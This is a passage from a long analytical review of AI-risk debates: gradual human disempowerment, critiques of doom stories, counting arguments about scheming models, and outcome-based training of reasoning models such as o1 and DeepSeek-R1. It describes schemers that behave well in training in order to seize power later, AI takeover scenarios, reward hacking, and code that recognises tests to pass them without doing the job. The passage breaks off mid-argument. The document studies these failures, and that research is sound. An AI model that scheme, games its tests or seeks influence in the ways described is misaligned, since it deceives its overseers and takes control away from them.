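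Kulveit answered that much depends on what "aligned" means. He meant AI that "does what the developer wants and approves" and handles conflicts between those wants without egregious mistakes. On that definition, he thinks the story can be convincing without misaligned AI or a human oligarchy. If aligned AI must instead carry out what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought, he agrees that gradual disempowerment involves misalignment, though by that standard so would most other ways for AI to go badly. Davidson replied that even on Kulveit's definition, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

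They also disagreed about the third premise. Kulveit does not believe that a few dozen people control a large state or company. He thinks the person at the top is often more like its servant. British officials, for example, do many things in the name of a king who has little say in them. He asked whom a government's AI would obey. If it serves the government as an institution, the officials may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it obeys the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship, which other officials and citizens would resist. Davidson asked why the officials would not see this coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI devoted to the state would not pursue the state's declared purposes, such as protecting its people.

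One commenter objected to the comparison with kings, pointing out that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and opponents later overthrew James II. The remaining royal powers faded peacefully after revolutions in America and France. On this reading, the history suggests that AI would seize a few countries by force and others would then surrender, which is much closer to an ordinary takeover story.

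The commenter found a better parallel in culture. The French court read Voltaire, and some aristocrats came to agree with writers who wanted to limit aristocratic power. But the court had few defenders who were as witty, whereas people who wanted to keep human control could use AI to produce material as engaging as their opponents'.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, takes the opposite view from Davidson. He calls gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome, even with AI aligned to its users and developers, unless something more dramatic goes wrong first. He doubts that humans would survive it for long.

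### Who keeps the income

Davidson separately argues that people as a group will keep most of the money whether or not AI systems earn wages, though perhaps only a small fraction of people will hold it. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, people can copy them so cheaply that competition will push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. If they still earn more than that, governments can tax the excess.

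A hypothetical country illustrates the disagreement. Households own all the AI, a flat tax takes 30% of all income, and the economy grows fivefold. Before and after this growth, the richest tenth of households own 90% of the capital, and wages are spread evenly.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 500 |
| Wages | 60 | 50 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 450 |
| State revenue | 30 | 150 |
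| Revenue from wages | 18 (60%) | 15 (10%) |
| Income of the other nine tenths of households, before tax | 58 | 90 |
| Their share of all income | 58% | 18% |

Davidson could point out that people still receive all income and decide what to buy, and that the AI systems have no money of their own. The state has five times as much to spend, and even the less wealthy households are better off. He would accept that the danger he recognizes, the concentration of economic power, has grown far greater, since the richest tenth now receive 82% of all income instead of 42%.

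Kulveit and colleagues would look at people's bargaining power. Before AI, a general strike would have cost the state at least the 18 units it raised from wages, and more in practice because machines would have stood idle without workers. After AI, a strike costs the state 15 units out of 150, so citizens have much less bargaining power even though they have more money.

Their property has also become more important to them. A co-author explained in the discussion that a worker who loses their savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. If the government seized the capital of the less wealthy nine tenths, they would lose 4 of their 58 units of income before AI and 45 of their 90 afterwards. This larger loss is one answer to Davidson's question of why property rights would matter more than they do now, since everyone already relies on the state to enforce them.

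The table doesn't show who decides how owners spend and invest their 450 units. Kulveit's example was Britain's tax authority, which collects money in the king's name, though the king now has almost no influence over how the government uses it. Similarly, human owners could receive an income on paper while AI managers reinvest nearly all of it.

The state in this example is not quite a rentier state, because it still gets most of its revenue from its own citizens. Owners who pay that much tax could demand political influence in return, as taxpayers often have. The richest tenth would hold most of that influence, which supports Davidson's expectation of concentrated power better than the paper's expectation that everyone loses power.

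Davidson also suggested a remedy for lost wages. The state could tax AI, give everyone a sum of money, and legally require them to invest it and spend only the returns. Everyone would then have an income that didn't need government approval each year. The households in the example would still depend on the government to respect their investments, but together they would start with far more than a tenth of the capital.

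Duvenaud told Wiblin that he liked the idea of arrangements that secure a surplus for people, but thought ownership was more fragile than it looks. He compared human owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. He added that ordinary people could not invest directly in private companies such as Anthropic and xAI, although nobody had set out to exclude them. Replying to the same argument, a commenter on Davidson's post said that such restrictions apply to AI systems at least as much as to people, and that they explain how some humans get richer than others, but not how AI gets richer than humans.

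Wiblin suggested a stronger mechanism, and Duvenaud agreed. AI systems may become more productive, intelligent and charismatic than people, and some will campaign for legal rights. It would be hard to deny them property forever, and once they had it they could invest more successfully than humans. Total human income in the table would then be less than 500 and keep falling as a share.

Duvenaud admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for how people would lose even a small permanent income. He expects a long comfortable period, with the danger coming after the economy has doubled many times and some basic resource, such as land or power, has become scarce again. By then, many might consider it selfish for a family to occupy an acre that could support millions of simulated minds. Wiblin objected that the Earth is tiny compared with the resources in space, so leaving people part of it would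 mean giving up very little. In reply, Duvenaud compared people to a monkey living in a jungle next to a growing city. A single government might protect the jungle, but if nobody can make promises on everyone's behalf, each new settler will want more of the land.

### Whether aligned AI would let people turn back

Davidson's third objection concerns timing. An AI takeover or a coup might be impossible to reverse by the time people noticed it, but gradual disempowerment would happen in plain view over years, and people could study it with the help of powerful AI. Everyone would also have stronger reasons to stop it as it got worse. He concluded that much of the work on this problem can wait.

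He also doubts that AI would remain slightly misaligned long enough for the story to play out, which would take years. The story differs most from other accounts of AI risk when AI systems do not seek power but still fail to represent people well. During those years, developers could assign millions of AI systems to alignment research, working more than a hundred times faster than humans. Either these systems are good enough to improve themselves, and the problem goes away, or they are bad enough to sabotage the work, and the risk is again power-seeking AI.

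Duvenaud agreed that truthful AI advisers are the biggest reason for hope, but gave two reasons they might not be enough. People can see a disaster coming and still fail to cooperate, as Europe's powers did before the First World War. Governments also may not let everyone have a fully loyal AI. Nearly everyone wants AI to refuse to help build bombs, but a government might also want it to refuse to help organize an effective protest. That could leave officials with unrestricted systems and citizens with restricted ones. He thought governments would feel more pressure to restrict citizens' AI once 30% or 40% of people had no job and plenty of time to agitate.

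In the discussion of Davidson's post, a co-author of the paper argued that even leaders with good advice might give up control. They might accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then inherits everything. Once some leaders accepted, others would have to do the same to compete. Davidson said this sounded like misaligned AI, because an AI that represented its owner's interests would not cause the problem. The co-author disagreed, but said his main worry was that safe AI would perform much worse than unsafe AI. People might know how to align their systems and still not do it, because competitors who skipped that step would beat them.

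If so, misaligned AI does the damage and competition explains why people use it. Davidson said he found the argument easier to accept in that form. By this point the two had similar views on how things could go wrong, but they still differed on what to do. Better alignment research might remove the main obstacle if it is technical, but if it is competition, people could have a complete technical solution and not use it.

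In his original notes, Davidson had already written the most convincing version of the story he could. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models for customers. The AI systems have some goals of their own but do not seek power. Customers prefer flattering systems to truthful ones, and people gradually decide that it is fine for machines to use resources for their own ends. Eventually anyone who wants to compete must use AI that keeps more than 99% of the value it creates and gives its owner the rest. People survive, but by human standards most of the future's value is lost. Davidson included successionism, the attitude that Critch had blamed for people's willingness to accept extinction. He found the story more persuasive than he had expected, but still did not think the scenario was a major threat compared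 with coups and power-seeking AI.

Another commenter noted that disempowerment makes ordinary misalignment more dangerous. If people remained economically indispensable, even fairly serious misalignment might not end in catastrophe. A co-author agreed, adding that even the worst governments have mostly not killed or starved a large fraction of their citizens, because they needed them. This argument seems sounder than the claim that obedient AI would disempower everyone, since it depends only on the loss of bargaining power shown in the table.

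### Models, measurements and later work

The paper contains one simple economic model, inspired by scenarios from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which the fraction of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, because cheap machine work makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore not show that workers were safe. The model covers only wages, so it does not address whether people would also lose their influence over culture and the state.

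Kulveit and colleagues also proposed metrics for the economy, culture and politics. The economic metrics include AI's share of output (counted separately from labour and capital), the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, researchers could track how much popular material people still create themselves and how many people form close relationships with AI. For politics, they could track how complex laws become, as a rough guide to whether citizens can still understand them.

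Most of these would measure how much AI does, which neither side disputes. Davidson would welcome AI that made most corporate decisions if it made them well and in the owners' interests. Deciding between the two views would require evidence about whether people can still change a decision they dislike. Kulveit and colleagues list two related open questions: how to distinguish helpful assistance from a loss of influence, and where the point of no return lies.

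Later in 2025, Kulveit and colleagues presented a version of the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, under a title that says humanity faces existential risk from gradual disempowerment. The argument in the abstract was almost unchanged. Duvenaud had discussed the difficult position of people after AGI on AXRP in March, and he later organized a workshop on what stable societies might look like after that point, called "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria" (Forethought, a research organization, interviewed him about his work). Douglas appeared on the same podcast, in Forethought's *Is Gradual Disempowerment Inevitable?*

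A follow-up project brought back one of the premises that the paper had dropped. GideonF (2025), who was mentored by Duvenaud, Douglas, Krueger and Kulveit, posted a summary of it in July, *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*. He considers AI systems that people can still switch off, and names competition as one cause of disempowerment and influence-seeking behaviour within social, political and cultural systems as another. This influence-seeking is closer to lobbying than to a coup, but it moves the argument back towards Christiano's view that something must resist correction.

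In the Future of Life Institute interview *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)* (December 2025), Duvenaud discussed how property rights might erode and why aligning AI with people could become unpopular. 80,000 Hours released his conversation with Wiblin, *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy*, in January 2026.

According to Wiblin's summary, Duvenaud put the probability of doom by 2100 at 70–80%, where doom means the destruction of much of what humanity values. That figure includes scenarios other than gradual disempowerment. He thought the most likely future would begin with some loss of human influence and end with either an alignment failure or a much faster takeover, perhaps a coup by whoever controls an automated army. He said the paper was meant to show that people might lose control even without a fast takeover.

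## How the critics of the stories updated

Davidson and Duvenaud debated what would happen if developers solved alignment. Other critics asked how well the stories fitted the systems people built after 2022. Some thought chatbots had shown alignment to be easier than the storytellers supposed. Others expected institutions to keep up with the technology. A third group thought catastrophe very likely, but expected it to come so abruptly that years of slow decline beforehand would hardly matter.

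Richard Ngo lost confidence in one of the stories before ChatGPT was released. In a comment under *What failure looks like* from 2020 or early 2021, he found the 2019 account of correlated failure too vague to test and ended by "downgrading my credence in this scenario". He asked whether AI would have to control armies, or only basic infrastructure, before people could no longer recover. He also asked how well the systems would have to cooperate to keep people from dealing with them one at a time. Christiano answered the second question in his 2023 talk by explaining how systems might turn against people at the same time without any agreement, but he left the first largely open.

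### Instructions taken as meant

Matthew Barnett was not hostile to gradual stories before ChatGPT. In a 2019 post, he argued that steady progress in AI could still be fast and leave some groups far more powerful than others. In 2023, as a researcher at Epoch, which studies AI trends, he asked what GPT-4 meant for older arguments about why alignment is hard.

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) addressed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had warned for years that a machine might carry out a badly stated wish literally. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called it "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes.

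Barnett separates three things: an AI understanding what people value, people having an explicit function that tells them how good any outcome is, and an AI caring about bringing good outcomes about. He agrees that MIRI never doubted the first, but reads its older writings as treating the other two as hard. He argues that GPT-4 made the second look much easier, because when asked whether an outcome is good, it gives roughly the answer an ordinary person would, in words anyone can read. The readable answer matters because a system that privately understood human values might lie about them or stay silent. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to query a later model, one that handled images as well as text, and use its answers as an adequate "human value function". He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about anything, but he offered to bet against anyone who thought near-future systems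 would be worse than people at telling good outcomes from bad ones.

MIRI's staff conceded some points. One wrote, in a remark Barnett quotes, that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match humans at general science. He called this an update to some of their models. Soares agreed that one possible reason for pessimism, that an AI might grow up with very little exposure to humanity, did not apply to language models, but he maintained that the hard part was making the AI care.

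This evidence weakens the gradual stories less than it weakens the broom example, because the systems in Christiano's and Cotra's stories already understand what people want. Barnett's point does threaten the claim in Part I that some goals are too hard to measure. If a model can judge whether a campaign helped Bob think clearly about Alice, developers can train on that judgement instead of votes. Christiano's best reply is his April 2021 story, where developers already train systems on what well-informed human judges would approve, and this fails because the systems control what the judges see. A model that judges about as well as an average person may be about as easy to fool. That is tolerable when it grades everyday answers, but much less so when another system is searching for whatever it will approve.

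By April 2024, Barnett expected misaligned AI systems to campaign for legal rights, get jobs and trade their labour for property, because this would serve their goals better than overthrowing institutions by force (*Matthew Barnett's Shortform*). Trade benefits both sides, so he thought such systems might well leave people better off. This is a good answer to the assumption that a system with its own goals must rebel. But people would keep benefiting only while they owned or did something the AI systems wanted to buy, and Duvenaud treats AI systems acquiring property as the point from which people's share of the economy keeps shrinking.

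In November 2025 he reaffirmed his position in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), written with two colleagues at Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI agents and hopes to automate the whole economy. They were answering critics who had told them that their work would destroy the world. They complained that the AI safety community had no standard argument or unifying text to respond to. Their more serious charge, made in the title, was that no observation could count against the predictions of doom. One reader objected that they accepted only empirical evidence.

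The charge does not fit Christiano well. In 2023 he said that if the problems were real, he expected clear experimental evidence in advance, and in 2026 he pointed to particular incidents. The charge applies better to the parts of the stories in which people do not recognize the harm until it is too late.

### Counting goals

The most technical dispute of these years was about Part II, and about whether training would produce influence-seeking systems at all.

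Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, had doubted the picture behind Part II before ChatGPT. In September 2022 he and Alex Turner, who had objected to Cotra's account of reward, proposed that training gives a mind many separate values, each triggered by particular situations, rather than a single overall aim. In late 2023 Pope and Nora Belrose, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, published the essay *AI is easy to control*. They pointed out that developers can read and change every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a human brain. They put the risk of an AI takeover at about 1%.

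That argument bears on Christiano's claim that overseers can suppress influence-seeking only while they know something the systems do not. Being able to inspect a model, copy it and rerun it under any conditions gives overseers this kind of advantage. How much it helps depends on whether people can interpret the numbers they read, and on who inspects the models once there are too many for people to check.

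The following February, Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attacked what they considered the main reason for expecting deceptive alignment. They took their statement of it from a 2023 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who uses the word "schemer" for a model that behaves well in training as a way of gaining power later. The argument runs as follows:

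1. A model that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because whatever it wants, scoring well now will help it later.
3. So, among the models that earn a high reward, there are more schemers than non-schemers.
4. Other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

Christiano's 2019 remark that the intended goal is a narrow target is a short version of the same argument.

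Belrose and Pope answer with a parody. Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair has more than 430 million digits. Researchers trained a network on only 992 of the pairs. The number of assignments that get all 992 right also has more than 430 million digits, and almost none of those assignments add correctly on the other pairs. By the logic of counting, the network should memorize its examples and fail on everything else. But such networks learn to add, and larger networks, which can represent even more wrong answers, usually generalize better.

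Ordinary training finds good networks even though bad ones are not hard to build. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on new ones. These networks were close to the good one that ordinary training found, but they did little better than guessing on new cases, while the good network got 98.5% of them right.

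The mistake, they argue, lies in the step from "there are more of these" to "we will probably get one of these". That step treats every possibility as equally likely, a rule philosophers call the principle of indifference. A die that can come to rest at any angle almost never balances on a corner. A short calculation shows how much depends on this step. Suppose there is one intended goal and there are *N* influence-seeking goals, and training is *r* times as likely to find any particular one of the latter as to find the intended goal. The probability of an influence-seeker is then *Nr*/(1 + *Nr*). With a million influence-seeking goals, an invented figure, the results are:

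| Chance of finding each influence-seeking goal, relative to the intended one | Probability that training produces an influence-seeker |
|---|---|
| Equal | 99.9999% |
| One millionth | 50% |
| One billionth | 0.1% |

Counting gives *N* but not *r*, which Belrose and Pope think is tiny. They argue that a model has patterns of behaviour, some of which people describe as pursuing a goal, rather than a separate compartment for a goal that training could fill with almost anything. Scheming would also require a model to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle cues that it could now succeed, while networks tend to learn functions that change little when their inputs change little. They conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Days later, Turner endorsed the objection in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* and called the case for deceptive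 alignment flimsy.

Defenders of the worry answered that Belrose and Pope should have counted networks instead of functions. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, pointed out that a simple function can be written in an enormous number of ways, since anyone can pad a short program with irrelevant extras. Someone who counts networks should therefore expect them to learn simple patterns and generalize. The parody fails against this version of the argument, which depends on whether a schemer's goals are simple.

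The researcher Steven Byrnes added in the discussion that for a capable enough system, every goal is compatible with good performance in training, because giving the right answers is the best way to advance any of them. He acknowledged that scheming takes extra computation, since the system has to keep track of both the truth and its story, and agreed that counting provides negligible evidence if scheming is ruled out for other reasons.

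Byrnes's point exposes a gap in the parody. Researchers know that networks generalize from testing them on new examples. A network that memorized its training data fails such a test, but a schemer would pass every test until it judged that it could win. The successes of machine learning therefore show that training finds sensible solutions wherever someone checks. They are weaker evidence about cases nobody can check in advance, which are the ones that matter in Part II.

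A sceptic in the same discussion still gave a good example. Researchers trained a program on a video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right and ignore the coin. When they moved the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games, the program learned to go for the coin, although many stranger rules would also have fitted those games.

By 2026 both sides had moved towards arguing about *r*. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post of May 2026, includes the condition in its definition, so the inference holds only when there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several kinds of motive that would all lead to nearly the behaviour that training selects for. Some systems seek influence through deployment, schemers want something that such influence would bring, and others run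 on a patchwork of more distant motives. Which of these motives appears, if any, depends on other properties that make some likelier than others. This account concedes Belrose and Pope's central point but does not accept their 0.1%. It also leaves the frequency of influence-seeking almost as uncertain as Christiano left it in 2019.

Belrose and Pope do not seem to have published a revised figure. The behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence against their claim that deep learning favours networks that generalize as people want. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because by METR's account the agents were concerned with their scoring rather than a distant goal. Belrose and Pope also claimed that training mostly teaches a model to imitate its data, but they wrote before developers began training models heavily on measured results, and the claim fits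 that practice less well.

### Institutions with time to adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, started out debunking claims about AI. Narayanan became known in 2019 for a talk on "AI snake oil", meaning products sold as able to predict things such as job performance when they cannot. Their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, accepts that AI may transform society as much as electricity did but predicts that this will take decades.

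They separate inventing a method from turning it into a useful product, and both from people adopting that product. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned buildings and working practices around them, which took about forty years. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its maker's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms.

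Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that competition will force firms to hand over control to AI. They argue that a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth buying, and that regulators can deal with the industries in which recklessness is profitable. They expect people's work to shift towards specifying what AI should do and supervising it. In response to the scenario in which a machine destroys the world by pursuing some absurd goal, they argue that nobody would give it consequential decisions until it had proved reliable in less important ones.

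Christiano's 2019 story challenges that last step, since an influence-seeker would also take care to prove reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can study and learn to detect. Whether they are right depends on the same unknown that divided Belrose and Pope from their critics. The defenders can agree that adoption will be slow, because Critch's slow route and gradual disempowerment could both take many years. Slow adoption gives people longer to respond, but does not by itself change the outcome. The speed limits also constrain hospitals far more than an AI company that uses its own models to write its software, which is where Christiano's 2026 account begins.

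Robin Hanson, whose 2019 reply to Christiano was based on the economics of agents, changed his emphasis more than his conclusion. In early 2023 he argued on Overcoming Bias that a sudden takeover requires a string of unlikely events, in which one system improves itself far faster than its rivals, its owners fail to notice, and its goals change radically along the way. But he took the possibility seriously enough to suggest that developers carry insurance and pay extra damages for smaller accidents that resembled the start of a takeover.

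Hanson was more relaxed about gradual change. He compared advanced AI to our descendants, who will also outcompete us and hold values we would dislike, and he thought that people who owned assets could live on them as retired people do now. He accepts much of what the gradual stories predict, including the loss of human dominance, but disputes that it is a catastrophe. Duvenaud's answer, as he told Wiblin, is that ownership is fragile when the owners are no longer needed.

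Since about 2024 Hanson has written a great deal about a slow failure he calls cultural drift. He thinks that rich, peaceful and increasingly similar societies no longer weed out harmful customs, and that falling birth rates are the clearest sign. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar argument about culture, but Hanson's mechanism doesn't require AI. Hanson, a critic of slow AI disaster stories, has thus come to believe that a civilization can drift into serious trouble without anyone intending it, and that its institutions may not correct the drift.

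### An abrupt end

In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that one AI system might improve itself so quickly that it overpowered everyone else. He was more pessimistic by 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. In a list of reasons for pessimism from that year, which Barnett quotes, he wrote that he was not asking for AI with perfect values, and that current methods were not on course to produce even an AI that would almost certainly refrain from killing everyone.

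Yudkowsky had also argued with Christiano, in late 2021, about how much warning the world would get. Christiano expected AI to speed up the economy visibly for years before the most dramatic changes. Yudkowsky thought the economy might look fairly ordinary until shortly before the end. They found one thing to bet on, whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. This is a modest point in Yudkowsky's favour, because progress in mathematics was faster than Christiano expected, but it does not show a jump of the kind Yudkowsky feared.

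In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems without understanding them, that the systems will end up wanting things nobody chose, and that one much smarter than people would win any conflict. They say the ending is easier to predict than the path to it, and they call for an international halt to the research. The book's website says an AI would pursue something other than what its trainers wanted because "there are many ways to perform well in training." This repeats the counting argument, which Belrose and Pope had objected to eighteen months earlier. A commenter who agreed that AI might kill everyone still found it unpersuasive as a general argument, because it would equally rule out image recognition, speech synthesis, and assistants that follow instructions in languages not used in their instruction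 training.

Christiano had already accepted part of the charge that the slow stage is a distraction. In 2019 Carl Shulman told him that his wording misled people into imagining a future without robot armies, and cited a Vox article that had taken Part I to mean human irrelevance and not extinction. Christiano agreed that he had understated the destruction, and that a robot takeover might follow within about a year of the slow loss of control. He had concentrated on the earlier stage because it was the last time people could have intervened. That is the best defence of the gradual stories against Yudkowsky and Soares. Even a short slow stage is when people gather evidence, pass laws and decide what to entrust to machines, and an account that skips to the end offers little guidance on any of this except that people should stop.

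*AI 2027*, a scenario that five writers published in April 2025, falls between the two positions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had commented under Christiano's 2019 post that its second part closely matched the older story in which an AI prepares in secret and then turns on people. In 2021 he wrote a year-by-year forecast that stopped at 2026. In *AI 2027*, a fictional company automates its own research during 2027, and within months its systems far exceed human ability. In the worse of the two endings, people then enjoy a few years of wealth and robot factories before the machines kill them in 2030. The pleasant boom and hidden loss of control resemble Christiano's second story, but they take less time and come after the decisive failure.

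AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* considers several goals a model might end up with and gives arguments for and against each. A model might adopt its developers' written rules or their intentions. It might learn a distorted version of these because some parts are easier to train than others, which is a smaller-scale version of Christiano's point about measurable goals. Or it might pursue reward itself, because trying to get reinforced is the strategy that training reinforces most.

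The dates have changed more. At the end of 2025 the scenario's forecasters published a new model that put the full automation of coding several years later than they had forecast in April. By the spring of 2026 they had moved their estimates earlier as coding agents improved, though still later than the scenario's 2027. They still expect events to move fast once research is automated, and Christiano has come much closer to them on that point.

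In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with several *AI 2027* authors in the magazine *Asterisk*, setting out what they agreed on. They all accepted that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built a system that outdid the best people at nearly all mental work, and that such a system would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agreed that alignment remained unsolved and that it would be dangerous for a company to automate its research in secret. They still disagreed about whether such a system was likely within the next few years.

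## Outcome-based training in reasoning models

In early 2024 Belrose and Pope could still claim that training mostly teaches a model to imitate its data. In Christiano's gradual failure story, by contrast, developers try many things, keep whatever scores well, and end up preferring systems chosen this way to systems whose steps they understand. When ChatGPT came out, this seemed a poor description of how companies built AI. It fits later reasoning models much better, although the results they are rewarded for are still very different from those in the gradual stories.

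### Imitation, approval and results

Companies train language models in stages and score them differently in each. In pretraining, the score depends only on how well the model predicts text that people wrote. Predicting a doctor's bad advice raises the score as much as predicting good advice, whatever happened to the patient.

Human feedback training rewards answers that people approve of. The model tries different answers and training reinforces those that score well, but a rater, or a model standing in for the rater, judges each answer before anyone has acted on it.

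Outcome-based training rewards a model for measured results, while *process-based supervision* rewards it for steps that a supervisor understands and approves, whatever their results. Suppose a model recommends investments. Under outcome-based training, the developer rewards the model based on what happens to the account balance. Under process-based supervision, an analyst scores the reasoning behind each recommendation and never revises the score, even if the investment fails. Outcome-based training can teach the model strategies the analyst would never have thought of, including fraud that doesn't show up in the balance. Process-based supervision can't reward fraud unless the analyst approves of it, but it also keeps the model close to what the analyst can follow. Christiano expected developers to choose outcome-based training because people who can't follow a decision can still see how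 it turned out.

### Why the first chatbots seemed a poor fit

The models of 2022 to 2024 learned mostly by imitation, with comparatively little human feedback at the end, and their behaviour reflected this. Abram Demski, in *o1 is a bad idea* (2024), wrote that GPT-4 did not make the naive mistakes discussed in the early days of AI safety, such as proposing to exterminate all life when asked for a plan to eliminate cancer. Demski had worked at MIRI and had often argued from such examples himself. He said he would have predicted more difficulty in building a system that both understood requests and cared about them as much as GPT-4 does, and he thought the evidence favoured Christiano in some of his debates with Yudkowsky. These models therefore supported Christiano's relative optimism, but they also made the premise of his story look doubtful.

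Others hoped the industry would keep its existing approach to training. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a December 2024 post, objected to using reinforcement learning to make the underlying models more capable. It accepted a final round of human feedback to make a model helpful, as long as this did not add much ability.

The change began inside OpenAI well before the public could see it. *An Alien Mind*, by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), dates the first convincing results from the project, called RLSlow, to mid-2023, a few months after GPT-4 came out. In November 2026 Pachocki published the perplexity of successive OpenAI models, a measure of how well they predict text. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, though they came out nearly three years apart. He concluded that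 OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning models and other training after the first stage. Toby Ord suspected that the scores were flat because of how OpenAI took the measurements, and OpenAI admits that it tested on little data. If Mowshowitz is right, training models to imitate text had stopped being the main source of improvement while outsiders were still drawing conclusions from it.

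### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released an early version of its model o1 on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to use its chain of thought well. A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school maths students, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. In simulated programming contests, GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 in the 89th. The AIME score of o1 rose steadily as OpenAI added more reinforcement learning.

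OpenAI did not publish the reward. A reader of Demski's post guessed that the company had scored individual reasoning steps as well as answers, and nothing OpenAI published at the time confirms or rules this out.

The Chinese company DeepSeek did publish its method. DeepSeek (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes two models. For the first, R1-Zero, researchers took a pretrained model and skipped the stage of imitating human examples. They trained it on problems in mathematics, programming contests and logic, with a reward made of two equally weighted parts:

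- accuracy, meaning that the final answer matched the known one or the program passed a set of prepared tests;
- format, meaning that the model put its reasoning and its answer in separate marked places.

The reward did not depend on what the reasoning said, so a right answer reached by bad reasoning counted as much as one reached by good reasoning. For each question the model produced 16 attempts, and the training procedure scored each attempt relative to the group. It subtracted the group's average reward and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards varied. If 6 of the 16 attempts were right and all had the correct format, each right answer would get about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. Training then made attempts like the right ones more likely and attempts like the wrong ones less likely.

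During training, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when researchers took the most common answer from 16 tries. Its reasoning grew much longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches. At one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. DeepSeek had deliberately given it no human-written examples of this reasoning to copy, because it hypothesized that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could find.

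R1-Zero also wrote solutions that were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. For the second model, R1, researchers therefore alternated training on selected examples with reinforcement learning, and tested the model after each stage.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Chinese maths olympiad | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 |
| R1 after a few thousand examples of readable reasoning | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 |
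| R1 after reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 |
| R1 after a larger, mixed set of examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| R1 after a second round of reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 |

The model trained on readable examples was worse at mathematics than the one trained by trial and error alone. Further trial and error closed most of the gap, but the model still did worse on the olympiad problems. DeepSeek attributed its weaker mathematics to the small number of examples. Researchers also added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the model slightly worse at its tasks.

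These results partly support the claim that systems chosen by results outperform systems whose steps people approve. They show that a simple reward for right answers can produce skills nobody demonstrated, and that making the reasoning readable slightly reduces performance. But DeepSeek never trained a version rewarded for approved steps, so there is no direct comparison. It avoided learned judges for reasoning tasks, whether they scored steps or answers, because it had seen models exploit such judges during large-scale training. Concern about reward hacking was therefore one reason DeepSeek relied on checks against known answers, which are harder to exploit.

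DeepSeek also predicted that this kind of training could master any task that a program can check, however hard it is for people. Christiano's argument has the same premise, which DeepSeek presented as a goal.

### How a shortcut spreads

Training that reinforces whatever scores well can go wrong without any intention on the model's part. Suppose a company trains a model to write programs and scores each attempt with an automatic test. Honest attempts pass 40% of the time. At the start, 1% of attempts use a shortcut, such as code that recognizes the test and returns the expected answers. The shortcut always passes but never does the job. After each round, training multiplies the weight of each strategy by exp(0.5 × pass rate).

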